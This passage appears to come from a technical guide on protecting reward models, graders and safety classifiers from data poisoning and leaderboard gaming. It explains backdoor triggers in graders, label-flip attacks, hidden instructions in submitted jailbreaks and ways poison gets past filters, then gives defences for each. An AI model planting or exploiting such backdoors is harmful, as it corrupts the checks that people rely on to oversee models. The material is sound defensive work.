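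An operator can also look for the votes that most affect a ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that estimates which few votes these are, removes them and fits the ranking again. Removing 0.003% of the votes changed first place on Chatbot Arena. A very close race would give the same result, so this doesn't mean that anyone cheated. But the operator can check whether the votes the method identifies came from related accounts. The method takes under three minutes on about 50,000 votes, though it can miss some fragile rankings. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were much more stable.

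Inspecting votes won't expose strategic prompting, because the votes can be honest. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by language or subject and giving each group equal weight. They also suggest countering nomination by limiting similar entries or giving less weight to results among low-ranked models. Reweighting reduced the largest rise from 15 places to 8, but the average model could still gain almost three places.

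Manipulated votes can also damage judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a reward-model test built from 16,000 Chatbot Arena preference pairs. Developers can also train reward models on published votes, and votes cast for one model regardless of what it wrote would become false preference labels. These labels would all favour that model's style, and flipped labels do the most damage when they favour the same kind of response. Before using such votes, a developer should ask for account information, or at least check whether one model wins unusually often in one batch.

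### Competitors that train on the test

A company can raise its model's benchmark ranking by training the model on the test questions. This is gaming rather than poisoning, because the company changes only its own model, not the test. It still matters to anyone who relies on an average score across many subjects.

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many parts of a benchmark a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They compared ranking by average score with ranking by mean win rate, which is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each part, averaged over the parts. The table gives the median over all the models they tested.

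| Benchmark | Ranked by average score | Ranked by mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 57 subjects and 22 models | 16 | 44.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks and 4,507 models | 13 | 22 |

If the ranking uses average scores, the developer adds up the possible gains per subject, largest first, until they cover the gap to the leader. A model that trails by an average of 3 points over 57 subjects needs 171 points in total. If it scores 45% on its weakest subjects and training raises those scores to 100%, each subject adds 55 points, so four are enough. Strong models therefore need to train on far fewer subjects than the median model. On MMLU, 14% of the models could reach first place by training on five subjects or fewer.

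The calculation favours the cheater, since it assumes perfect scores on every chosen subject and no losses elsewhere. Mean win rate requires cheating on more subjects, because a large gain on one subject can only take the model past each rival once. However, mean win rate also depends on which models are compared. When no models tie, it gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that Fleisig and colleagues identify as the reason nomination works. A ranking rule that resists one kind of manipulation may therefore be open to another. RewardBench averages its scores across tasks, so large gains from cheating on a few tasks can raise its totals.

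Gaming a leaderboard becomes part of a poisoning attack when the model that climbs the ranking contains a backdoor. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) built models that ranked well despite hidden harmful behaviour in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*. Of the 24 leaderboards they examined, 12 both published their test material and accepted outside submissions. A high rank is therefore a poor reason to build a judge on an unknown publisher's model.

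### Poisoned graders

Tong and colleagues poisoned a grader based on Mistral 7B that scores answers from 1 to 5. They trained a second model to include the trigger in every answer, and had the grader score that model's answers to 80 questions. Their attack success rate is the share of those answers that got a 5.

The three levels of access differ in what the attacker controls. An attacker with minimal access, such as someone who posts text on the web, controls only the texts, so for this level the researchers added the trigger to answers that already had top marks. An attacker with partial access, such as a dishonest annotator, controls both texts and labels. One with full access also chooses which samples to poison. The table shows the results with a rare word as the trigger and 10% of the training data poisoned.

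| Access | Average mark before | Average mark after | Answers given a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Partial | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25.0% |
| Full | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

The unpoisoned grader gave none of these answers a 5. An attacker with full access who poisoned only 1% of the data got top marks for 81.2% of answers. That figure applies to an insider or a dishonest publisher, and is weak evidence of what an annotator could do at 1%.

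The jump from 25% with partial access to 93.8% with full access is surprisingly large. About a fifth of the training answers already had top marks, so the partial attack changed the mark on roughly 8% of the data and the full attack on 10%. That difference seems too small to explain the whole jump. The order also reversed when the trigger was a writing style, with partial access getting top marks for 85% of answers and full access for 62.5%. A defender should therefore treat a dishonest annotator as a serious threat to a grader, even though the rare-word result looks modest.

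Clean accuracy was a poor warning sign of poisoning in these tests. Tong and colleagues measured it as exact agreement with GPT-4o-mini's scores. It was only 42.5% before any poisoning and ranged from 20% to 55% afterwards, with no steady pattern.

When an attacker with full access poisoned a pairwise grader, it preferred the attacker's model to a Gemma model 95% of the time, up from 22.5%. Partial access had no such effect. The full attack would have been easier to notice here, because clean accuracy fell from 78.8% to 53.8%.

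They also tried to make a grader give a competitor the lowest mark. When the attacker had partial or full access, the poisoned grader gave that mark to at least 95% of the competitor's answers, but the unpoisoned grader had already given it to 64% to 81%. This attack also requires the competitor's model to write the trigger, which is much less plausible.

The same method worked on other kinds of judge. With 10% of its training data poisoned, a small Llama guard model passed 82.9% of harmful prompts as safe, up from 45.0% before the attack, while its clean accuracy stayed at 92.7%. These figures come from the paper's results table, but its abstract gives 89% instead of 82.9%, and one passage gives 83.9%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A model that ranks search results put the poisoned document first for 96.9% of queries, up from 0.7% before the attack.

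In tests, averaging the poisoned grader's weights with another grader's removed the backdoor, but someone has to suspect a backdoor before trying this. One clue was that GPT-4o-mini gave the attacker's answers an average score of 1.61, while the poisoned grader gave them 4.90.

### Separate test sets and unrelated graders

A developer should get at least one test set from people who had no part in producing the training data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) does this for its prompts, about 70% of which are unpublished questions from real users. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, but the new test is also harder, so the drop doesn't show how much familiar prompts had raised their scores. The developer should trace the labels as carefully as the prompts, since even RewardBench 2 uses GPT-4o to judge some of its answers.

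The separate set can be small. As in the check for false alarms in a safety classifier, about ten items per subject are enough to expose a large fault if careful people agree on the answers.

Few people should be able to change the test set, and they should not be the people who supply or edit the training data. The developer can store a fingerprint of the test file and check the file against it before each test. Keeping part of the test set private makes that part harder to train on or imitate. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for safety judges, publishes only some of its labels and keeps more detailed annotations for internal checks.

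The drawback of keeping a test private is that outsiders can't inspect it and must trust its owner. For example, FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark with hidden questions. Its creator, Epoch AI, didn't disclose that OpenAI had paid for it until after OpenAI had announced its own results on the benchmark. An outside auditor with access to the whole set would reduce the need to trust the owner.

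The most useful check on a model-based grader is to have a second, unrelated grader mark the same answers. The second grader should have a different base model and different training data, with labels from different people or models. Two graders trained on the same public dataset may share a backdoor, in which case their agreement would not be evidence that either is clean.

The average gap between the two graders' marks, calculated separately for each model they assess, is a better measure here than exact agreement, since honest graders often differ by a mark. If the gap on a single answer typically varies by 1.2 marks, the average over 80 answers is accurate to about 0.13, so a difference like the one between 4.90 and 1.61 would be easy to detect.

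A careful attacker might use the trigger in only one answer in ten. If the trigger adds three marks each time, the average gap between the two graders' scores grows by 0.3, which a test of 80 answers could easily miss. With 400 answers, the margin of error falls to 0.06 and the same increase is easy to detect. Because one grader may be stricter than the other, the developer should look for a model whose gap differs from the other models' gaps, then have people read the answers on which the graders disagree most.

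## Screening the data before training

A developer can find some poisoned samples before training a judge on them, which usually takes less work than repairing the judge later. The developer needs several checks because each one misses some kinds of poison.

| Step | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record each sample's history and restrict write access | Secret changes to the files | Poison already in the data when it arrived |
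| 2. Limit how much each contributor can add | One person supplying all the poison | Someone with many accounts, or an insider |
| 3. Have independent people repeat the labels | Flipped labels, and false labels on added texts | Clean-label poisoning, and false labels on pairs where honest people disagree |
| 4. Run automated screens | Poison that looks different from ordinary data | Poison that resembles ordinary data |
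| 5. Review flagged samples and some random ones | Errors that a careful reader recognises | Poison that looks correct, or is too rare to turn up |

### Provenance and write access

In March 2026, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from seven other countries published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance for organisations that build or buy AI systems. It advises them to secure data from the outset, because prevention often works better than detection, and to keep outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it. According to the guidance, attackers are already poisoning AI training data, though it doesn't describe a particular case.

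*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends keeping records in a signed log in which people can add entries but can't alter old ones. Anyone who revises the data, including human feedback used in training, signs the new version. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the data.

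For a reward model or safety classifier, the log should show who wrote each training text, who labelled it and who changed it afterwards. Suppose an employee changes 32 labels in a safety classifier's training file from "unsafe" to "safe". A script that compares the file with the signed originals will find all 32, however large the dataset is. If the employee has permission to sign changes, the log will show who made them but not that they were wrong, so a second person should approve every label change.

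A log can't reveal poison that came from the supplier. NCSC-NZ points out that a matching fingerprint only proves that a file hasn't changed since its publisher released it. But if someone finds a suspicious sample by other means, the developer can use the log to pull out everything else from the same source.

Some of the official advice fits judges less well. The NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples. That can work when the attacker flips labels on a common subject, but Bowers et al. and Souly et al. found that more clean data gave almost no protection against a secret trigger. The guidance also treats sudden changes in a model's performance as a sign of attack and slow changes as a sign of drift in the input data, but a backdoor may cause neither kind of change.

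### Limits on each contributor

Limiting how many samples each person can contribute forces an attacker to control more accounts. For preference data, the developer should also limit how many pairs each annotator can label on a single subject. Otherwise, an annotator allowed to label 1% of 30,000 pairs could label 300, including all 40 pairs about one company.

If no account may label more than 10% of the pairs on a subject, an attacker needs six accounts to reverse the majority when honest annotators all agree about the company. When they split 70 to 30, three accounts may be enough, because each can flip about 7% of the labels.

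The limit should apply to the number of samples that reach the training set, including every variant that a language model writes from a submitted jailbreak. Applying the limit to each group of nearly identical texts also helps, since someone running many accounts may reuse the same material.

For data from the web, the NSA suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. A developer could similarly wait until several unconnected users have submitted a new kind of jailbreak before training on it. Waiting would delay protection against that jailbreak, so it makes more sense for routine updates than for emergencies.

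### Repeated labels

Suppose three people label each sample and the majority decides. If 5% of annotators work for an attacker and the developer assigns samples at random, the chance that at least two of the three are dishonest is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

In a dataset of 33,000 samples, the attacker would control about 240 labels, compared with 1,650 if one person labelled each sample. With five labels per sample, the attacker would control about 38.

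Voting gives less protection when honest people disagree. If each honest annotator has a 70% chance of preferring answer A, two of them will split on 42% of pairs, and a dishonest third annotator then decides the result. If honest annotators are right about a safety label 95% of the time, they split on only 9.5% of texts, so repeated labels protect moderation data better than preference data.

Label checks should also expose much of the poison in the safety classifier experiments. Bowers and colleagues labelled harmful questions "harmless", and Huang and colleagues got harmless texts into the training data with the label "unsafe". An honest person who read those texts would probably correct most of the labels. Correcting a label can be better than deleting the sample, because a harmful question that contains the secret phrase and has the right label teaches the classifier to ignore the phrase.

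The main drawback of relabelling is cost. At one text a minute, labelling 33,000 samples once more takes 550 hours. A language model could do the first pass, but Bowers and colleagues' trigger implied that the text should not be flagged, and such wording might sway the labelling model too. Developers on a small budget should reserve human labels for data from outside the company.

### Screening submitted jailbreaks

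The first automated screen can run before a pipeline turns submitted jailbreaks into training samples. Huang and colleagues had a small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inspect each submission for hidden instructions to the model that writes variants of it. They tested it on 300 ordinary jailbreaks and on 18 poisoned ones for each of seven attacks.

The screen wrongly flagged 3.8% of the ordinary jailbreaks and missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones. Its miss rate was highest for the attacks aimed at programming problems (24.1%) and multiple-choice questions (18.5%). These two figures are rough because the researchers had few examples of each attack.

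In the main setup, 18 of 900 submissions were poisoned. At the average error rates, the screen would catch about 16 of them and flag 34 ordinary ones. The two it missed would produce about six training samples, instead of 60 without screening. To get 18 past the screen, an attacker would need about 175 submissions, or 75 of the kind hardest to detect. A limit on submissions per account would make either number harder to reach.

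The researchers also had the screen try to remove the hidden instructions and keep the rest. It deleted the entire text of 35% of the poisoned submissions it detected, and it left parts of the attack's structure in 56%. With only 50 flagged submissions, a developer could discard them or have a person read them.

The hardened data-writing model described earlier cut false alarms on law questions from 98% to 0%, but the test used attacks fixed in advance and didn't cover backdoors. Huang and colleagues cite other work in which attackers got past this model and various detectors.

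### Filters for unusual words and subjects

Other screens look for samples that differ from a trusted dataset. Draganov and colleagues tested three of them on the data from their *Insider Training* experiments, in which poisoned prompts helped a grader teach a model to favour turkeys or the United Kingdom:

- a word-frequency filter, which flags samples containing words that are much more common than in the trusted data
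- a semantic filter, which turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and flags texts that are closer to others in the suspect data than to the trusted data
- a language model, GPT-5-mini, which looks through the whole dataset for suspicious themes and then checks each sample against them

For comparison, they also removed about 10% of the samples at random. Each table cell gives the share of poisoned prompts caught, then the share of clean prompts wrongly flagged.

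| Filter | Turkeys, 25% poisoned | United Kingdom, 25% poisoned | United Kingdom, prompts from a public dataset, 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 7%, 11% | 7%, 11% | 8%, 12% |
| Word frequency | 32%, 1% | 11%, 1% | 6%, 3% |
| Semantic | 68%, 1% | 6%, 0% | 11%, 0% |
| Language model | 19%, 0% | 7%, 3% | 23%, 16% |

The semantic filter's 68% on the turkey dataset was by far the best result, and would reduce the share of poisoned prompts there from 25% to about 10%. On the first United Kingdom dataset, the same filter would reduce the share only from 25% to 24%.

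The difference probably reflects how common the two subjects are. Turkeys appeared in 0.1% of the ordinary data and the United Kingdom in 2.2%, so a cluster of prompts about turkeys stood out more. An attacker who chooses a rare subject may need fewer poisoned samples, but those samples may also be easier to notice. Two subjects are too few to establish this trade-off.

Detection rates also don't show whether a filter stopped the attack. Models trained on the filtered data chose the United Kingdom less often, but removing data at random had much the same effect, so the drop may have been due to chance. The filters did better than random removal on the turkey data.

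These filters can fail badly on moderation data. Draganov and colleagues tuned two of them on ordinary data to produce a chosen false positive rate, then applied them to a clean set of harmful prompts like those developers use to teach a model to refuse.

| Intended false positives | Semantic filter | Word-frequency filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 0% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 77.6% |

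At the loosest setting, the word-frequency filter would have removed more than three-quarters of the clean harmful prompts. A developer should tune such a filter on trusted moderation data, separately for safe and unsafe texts, and check its false positives before deleting anything.

### Ranking preference pairs by a reward model's features

Flipping a label doesn't change the texts, so a filter that checks only the texts can't detect it. *SAFER*, which reported the earlier experiment on flipping safety-related labels, also describes a way to find preference pairs whose labels conflict with a reward model's internal representation of safety.

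Shi and colleagues first trained a reward model on the data. With the sparse autoencoder from that experiment, they extracted 16,384 internal features and looked for those that differed most between preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o rated how closely these were related to safety, and the researchers kept 32. Some were active in safe answers, such as refusals to help with a crime, and others in unsafe ones, such as insults. Each pair then gets a score:

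score = S(preferred answer) − S(rejected answer),

where S is the total activity of the safe features minus that of the unsafe ones, divided by the answer's length. A low score means that the label favours the answer that looks less safe. Flipping a label reverses the sign, so a pair that scored 6 would score −6 and move towards the bottom of the ranking.

They removed the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs and trained new reward models. The table shows their safety scores on RewardBench.

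| Training data | 1-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| 4% removed at random | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| 4% removed by the gap between the two answers' rewards | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| 4% removed by *SAFER*'s ranking | 94.2 | 96.5 |

The gains from *SAFER* are small but probably real. In both models, using it to remove between 2% and 10% of the pairs always gave a higher safety score than removing the same share at random. Scores for ordinary chat stayed about the same or improved slightly. Training the autoencoder and extracting the features took only about 15 hours on a consumer graphics processor.

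However, the researchers were cleaning up ordinary noise and didn't test whether the ranking finds labels planted by an attacker. The ranking should work best on flipped labels that mark harmful answers as better. It would probably miss a planted preference for one company's products, because the 32 features concern safety. The reward model also learns from the suspect data, so heavy poisoning could distort the features.

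A low score also doesn't prove that a label is wrong. In one of their examples, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The preferred answer gives writing advice, and the rejected one is a refusal based on a literal reading of the request. The label is right, but the pair scores −1.39. Deleting such pairs automatically could teach a reward model to favour needless refusals, so a person should check the lowest-ranked pairs before any are deleted.

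### Poison that content filters rate as safe

A training sample can be dangerous without containing anything harmful. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared openly harmful samples with disguised ones that read like ordinary questions and answers. A Llama Guard classifier rated 13 of 100 openly harmful samples as safe, but 93 of 100 disguised ones.

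Filters for text quality were no better at finding the disguised samples. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned samples with 1,900 clean ones and kept the 10% that a quality filter rated highest. None of the openly harmful samples passed, but more than 90 of the disguised ones did, so the filter raised the share of disguised poison from 5% to about 45%. Three chat models trained on the remaining data gave answers with average harm ratings of 3.3 to 4.0 out of 5, compared with about 1.7 for models trained on filtered clean data.

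In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that traits can pass between models through text that appears unrelated to those traits. They had a model that favoured a subject, such as the United Kingdom, answer ordinary questions, then removed the answers that mentioned the subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour it. The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data.

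One of those defences was much stronger than a real developer could manage. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that the researchers told GPT-5-mini what the attack was, how it worked and which subject it promoted. The model checked every sample three times, and the researchers removed any sample it flagged even once. Another defence had GPT-5-mini reword every answer. Neither stopped the attack, and the researchers still can't say which part of the data carries the preference.

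Limiting how much data comes from each source may work where these filters failed. The effect depended on the share of poisoned samples rather than their number, and in one test a dataset that was half poisoned had no effect. If a developer gets data from several unconnected sources, an attacker would find it hard to poison a large enough share. The researchers also used the method to plant backdoors, though this did not work for every combination of subjects.

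Both studies trained chat models, so it is unclear how far their results apply to reward models or safety classifiers. They are still good reasons not to assume that data is clean just because it passed a content filter.

### Measuring a sample's effect on training

Influence-based methods estimate how a sample affects the trained model, regardless of how its text looks. The developer needs a small set of trusted pairs and estimates whether training on a suspect pair would make the model better or worse at ranking the trusted pairs.

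Take a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. Let d be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's for the suspect pair, and t the same difference for a trusted pair. If m is the suspect pair's current margin and η the learning rate, one training step on the suspect pair changes the trusted pair's margin by

η(1 − σ(m)) × (d · t),

where d · t is positive if the two pairs favour the same kind of answer and negative if they favour opposite kinds. Suppose d · t is 2 and m is 3. A correct label raises the trusted margin by about 0.1η, while a flipped label lowers it by about 1.9η. The flipped label stands out by both its sign and its size.

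The sign is more useful than the size. If the model learns the false labels on a repeated answer, the size shrinks, and filters for high-loss pairs fail for the same reason. In this simple model, the sign still stays negative.

The method depends heavily on the trusted pairs. If none of them concerns the subject under attack, d · t may be close to zero and the poisoned pair will look harmless. An honest minority opinion also gets a negative value, so a negative value justifies inspecting a pair but doesn't prove poisoning. The calculation is only approximate for a large neural network because its features change during training.

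Li and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a sample's effect on a model can reveal harm that isn't visible in its text. They measured how samples would change a chat model's weights, and found that the changes from harmful and benign samples partly overlapped in the lower layers but were largely distinct in the upper ones. They also designed their disguised poison to push the model in the same direction as openly harmful data, so a screen that measures this direction might have caught it. They didn't test such a screen, and an attacker who knew about it could try to evade it too.

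### Reviewing flagged and random samples

Reading random samples is the simplest check, but it takes a lot of work when poison is rare. With k poisoned samples in a dataset of n, the chance that s random samples include at least one is about

1 − (1 − s/n)^k.

If 32 of 33,000 samples are poisoned, reading 500 gives about a 39% chance of finding at least one. A 95% chance requires reading about 3,000. Even then, a reviewer would find only three of the 32 on average, so the aim is to find one bad sample and trace its source.

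This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every poisoned sample they read. A developer can test that by mixing 20 samples with known false labels into the review pile and removing them afterwards. If reviewers notice 14 of the 20, they catch about 70%, and the number they must read for a 95% chance of catching at least one poisoned sample rises from 3,000 to about 4,200.

An automated screen reduces the number of samples reviewers have to read to find each poisoned one. A screen with the average error rates from *Rapid Poison*, 3.8% false positives and 10.3% misses, would flag about 1,250 clean samples and 29 of the 32 poisoned ones. Reviewers would read about 44 flagged samples for each poisoned one, compared with about 1,000 if they read at random. Reading all the flagged samples at one a minute would take roughly 21 hours. Those error rates come from submitted jailbreaks with hidden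 instructions, so they don't predict how well a screen would work on another dataset.

The same screen is much more efficient on the 900 submitted jailbreaks, where about one in three flagged submissions would be poisoned. Developers should therefore screen jailbreaks before a language model generates variants of them, and then check a sample of the variants.

Reviewers should read some randomly chosen samples even if the screen seems to work well. If an attacker added 310 poisoned samples so that 32 would get past the screen, the other 278 would be flagged, and someone would probably notice them. But an attacker who can test samples against the same screen may submit only those that pass. None of the poisoned samples would then be flagged, and reviewers could discover the attack only by reading the randomly chosen samples.

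### Choosing screens for preference and moderation data

The right screens depend on what clean data looks like. In preference data, most texts are ordinary and many labels are debatable. Moderation data normally includes harmful text, but people usually agree on which texts are harmful.

| Screen | Preference data | Moderation data |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated labels | Useful where people mostly agree | Very useful, especially for data from outside |
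| Search for hidden instructions | Useful if a language model writes or labels the data | Essential for submitted jailbreaks |
| Word-frequency and semantic filters | Can find added pairs about a rare subject, but not flipped labels | Only after tuning on trusted moderation data |
| Content and quality filters | Can find openly harmful texts | Poor, since harmful texts belong in the data |
| Ranking by internal features | Promising for safety-related labels | Untested in *SAFER*, which used preference pairs |
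| Influence on trusted examples | Suitable if the trusted pairs cover the subject | Possible in principle, with trusted texts of both kinds |

For preference data, a developer should start with the labels by comparing annotators on each subject and then having new annotators relabel the pairs that the feature ranking or influence method flags as most suspicious. Filters that use only the texts are mainly useful for checking newly added pairs.

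In moderation data, the best thing to look for is a mismatch between a text and its label. A person or an unrelated model should do the checking, starting with harmful requests labelled "safe" and texts labelled "unsafe" that contain no harmful request. The existing safety classifier is poorly suited to this because it will disagree with many correct labels on new jailbreaks, which the pipeline collected because they got past it.

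## Limiting, finding and repairing damage in the trained judge

Some poisoned samples will get past any screen. A developer can train the judge so that a small number of them does less harm, search the trained judge for faults, and repair or replace it if it finds any.

### Losses that allow for false labels

The ordinary loss for a preference pair treats every label as correct. A corrected loss starts from the assumption that each label has the same small chance ε of being reversed. Let L(m) = −log σ(m) be the ordinary loss at margin m. The corrected loss C should equal the ordinary loss on the true label once it is averaged over these random reversals, which gives two conditions:

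(1 − ε)C(m) + εC(−m) = L(m)

(1 − ε)C(−m) + εC(m) = L(−m).

Multiplying the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, leaves

C(m) = [(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

When a pair has ten labels, one of them false, and the reward model's margin is 3, the ordinary loss shrinks the margin because the nine correct labels push it up by a total of 0.43 and the false one pushes it down by 0.95. With ε = 0.1, the corrected loss increases the total upward push to 1.55 and the downward push to 1.08. The net upward push of 0.47 equals what ten correct labels would produce under the ordinary loss.

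The developer has to choose ε. *TPO* (2026) tests rDPO, the version of this correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped. The paper picks ε from three values by checking each against clean validation data, which a developer who distrusts the labels may not have.

### Why chosen flips defeat the correction

The correction works only if the false labels are spread evenly, but an attacker can concentrate them. Kusaka and colleagues argue that the most realistic attacker is a malicious annotator who can change only labels.

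Suppose 10% of all labels are false, but the share is 60% on pairs about one company. Honest annotators all prefer the same answers. A reward model trained with the ordinary loss would give the better answer a 40% chance of being preferred. With the correction, the chance is

(0.4 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2) = 37.5%,

so the correction has made the damage slightly worse. It treats the less common label as the likelier mistake, and on this subject the less common label is the true one.

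It also does almost nothing when the attacker flips few labels. Wu and colleagues' attack flipped 0.3% of a safety dataset, so the matching ε would be 0.003. ALIBI, the noise-based defence that failed there, did better on Amazon product preferences. With 10% of the labels flipped, it reduced the success of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%, and of demotion attacks to about 40%.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence against label flips chosen by an attacker. It uses the earlier result that, for simple policies, a flip's effect depends only on the difference between the two answers' features. The developer can therefore calculate the size of this effect for every pair before training, and flipping the labels doesn't change the calculated size. One version removes the K pairs where a flip could do the most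 harm, where K is the largest number of labels the attacker might have flipped. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight, and neither version tries to identify the false labels.

They prove a limit on how far an attack can move the training gradient from its clean value. For example, take 10,000 pairs and K = 100, where a flip on one of the 100 most sensitive pairs has an average effect of 1.8 and a flip on the next pair has an effect of 1.0. Without the defence, 100 flips can move the average gradient by at most

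100 × 1.8 / 10,000 = 0.018.

After trimming, the flips can move it by at most 100 × 1.0 / 9,900, or about 0.010. But trimming also discards honest pairs, and the paper's general formula allows up to 0.028 for that loss. The total guarantee is then 0.038, which is weaker than the guarantee without trimming. The actual loss may be much smaller than the formula allows, but the proof doesn't show that trimming beats ordinary DPO. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee doesn't rank methods.

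The experiments are more encouraging, though only for one kind of attack. They used 160,000 pairs from SHP with 30% of the labels flipped, and measured the distance between the trained policy and one trained on clean data.

| Attack | Comparison method | Soft version | Trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips on the most sensitive pairs | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.018 |
| Flips chosen to reach a target policy | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.118 |

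The first row is close to a best case, because the attack flips the kind of pairs that trimming removes. The second row uses a targeted attack that Yang and colleagues designed earlier. All three methods in that row also penalize moving away from the starting policy, and trimming reduces the distance by only 9%.

At lower poison rates, losing clean data could do more harm than the attack. This is a serious drawback, since the attacks on reward models described earlier flipped 0.3% to 5% of the labels. The guarantee also fails if the developer sets K too low. The main results are for policies that only learn weights for 384 fixed text features, so these results don't show how well trimming would protect a large reward model.

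### Training several judges on separate data

Another approach is to divide the training data into parts, train one judge on each part, and let the judges vote. A poisoned sample goes into only one part, so it can affect only one vote. Training several judges on all the data with different random seeds would not limit the damage this way, because every judge would learn from the same poisoned samples.

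With 25 judges, the number of parts an attacker has to corrupt depends on how clearly the clean judges would have agreed.

| Votes for the correct verdict | Votes against | Parts the attacker must corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 13 |
| 21 | 4 | 9 |
| 17 | 8 | 5 |
| 14 | 11 | 2 |

If 21 of the 25 judges would call a request unsafe without poisoning, eight poisoned samples cannot change the verdict, even if one sample is enough to corrupt a judge. Real attacks usually take more than one sample per judge. Bowers and colleagues planted a backdoor in a safety classifier with 32 samples, which would put only one or two in each part if scattered over 25 parts. If corrupting each part still required 32, the attacker would have to add roughly 740 samples for nine parts to receive enough by chance.

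The developer should put all of a contributor's samples in the same part of the training data, rather than assigning each sample separately. Wu and colleagues point out that 70 annotators labelled the roughly 330,000 question-and-answer pairs in a public safety dataset, so four dishonest ones could poison nearly 6% of it. With each annotator's work kept together, those four can affect at most four of the 25 judges, and any verdict with at least 17 correct votes is safe. All the variants of one submitted jailbreak should stay together for the same reason.

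Splitting the training data lowers accuracy, because each judge learns from only a small part of it. If the developer has 33,000 samples, each of the 25 judges trains on only 1,320. Every request also has to go through all 25 models, which takes a lot of compute for a safety classifier that screens all traffic. Using fewer parts would reduce both problems but weaken the protection. If the judges share a poisoned base model, the vote gives no protection, because every judge has the backdoor.

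Reward models need one more step, because each model's scores can be offset by a different constant. The developer can subtract from each model's scores its average on a shared set of answers, then take the median. None of the experiments on judges described so far tests this kind of division, so it is unknown how much accuracy a reward model or safety classifier would lose.

Other methods rely on agreement between models or contributors but offer no guarantee. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains two reward models that select training pairs for each other, on the theory that each can filter out wrong labels the other would keep. With 40% of the labels noisy, this raised the RewardBench score by up to 9.94 points. But if most labels about one company are false, both models may learn the false preference and select the falsely labeled pairs for each other.

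COBRA sorts contributors into trusted and suspicious groups, checks how consistent each group's scores are, and gives reliable groups more influence. Shi and colleagues place it among methods that filter preference data by rules of thumb or by combining several models. This approach depends on the trusted group being honest, and it could also reduce the influence of an honest minority with different preferences.

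### Guarantees against the worst attack

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can do more than a certain amount of damage. The vote count above gives one. A simple average provides another example. Suppose a program keeps a running estimate θ of an average whose true value is 0, and updates it with each new number z:

new θ = (1 − η)θ + ηz.

An attacker supplies 5% of the numbers that a program uses to compute an estimate. The attacker can see the current estimate, but the program rejects any number above 1. The attacker's best strategy is to always send 1, which brings the expected estimate to 0.05 in the long run. The proof requires limits on how often poisoned data arrives and how extreme it can be, but not a description of the attack.

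*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* calculates such limits for attackers who watch a model learn and adapt their poisoned data in response. Most earlier certificates assumed that the attacker changed the data once, before training. Adaptive attackers are relevant to companies that keep updating a reward model with new user feedback.

The paper applied the method to HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rate answers for qualities such as helpfulness. The guaranteed limit on damage varied greatly with the learning rate and the penalty on large weights, and poor choices of these settings left the model open to much more damage. A developer could therefore use the certificate to choose safer training settings. In the paper's image experiments, the attacks tested did less damage than the certificates allowed, which is consistent with the guarantee.

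The HelpSteer reward model was very simple and learned only how to weight a fixed list of numbers that BERT, an older language model, produced for each answer. The paper leaves deep networks trained on human feedback to future work. A certificate also covers only the kind of damage it measures, so a limit on average error doesn't rule out a complete failure on one rare subject or after a secret phrase.

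*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* also provides guarantees for the policy. It calculates a range of reward functions that fit the data, allowing for some corruption, then trains the policy to do well under a pessimistic choice from that range. If an answer's score could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.0 given the data, the policy gains little by favouring that answer. This should help most against promotion attacks on rare subjects, where there are few honest pairs to narrow the range. The guarantees depend on how well the data covers the possible answers.

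### Why good test results are weak evidence

An ordinary accuracy test misses secret triggers and is also poor at detecting targeted errors. If a subject makes up one test item in 1,000, getting it completely wrong lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. If a judge is right 95% of the time, chance alone can move its score on a 1,000-item test by about 1.4 points either way.

Red-teamers are also very unlikely to guess a secret phrase. If the phrase is two words from a vocabulary of 24,000, there are 576 million possibilities, so 10,000 random attempts would have about a 1 in 58,000 chance of including it.

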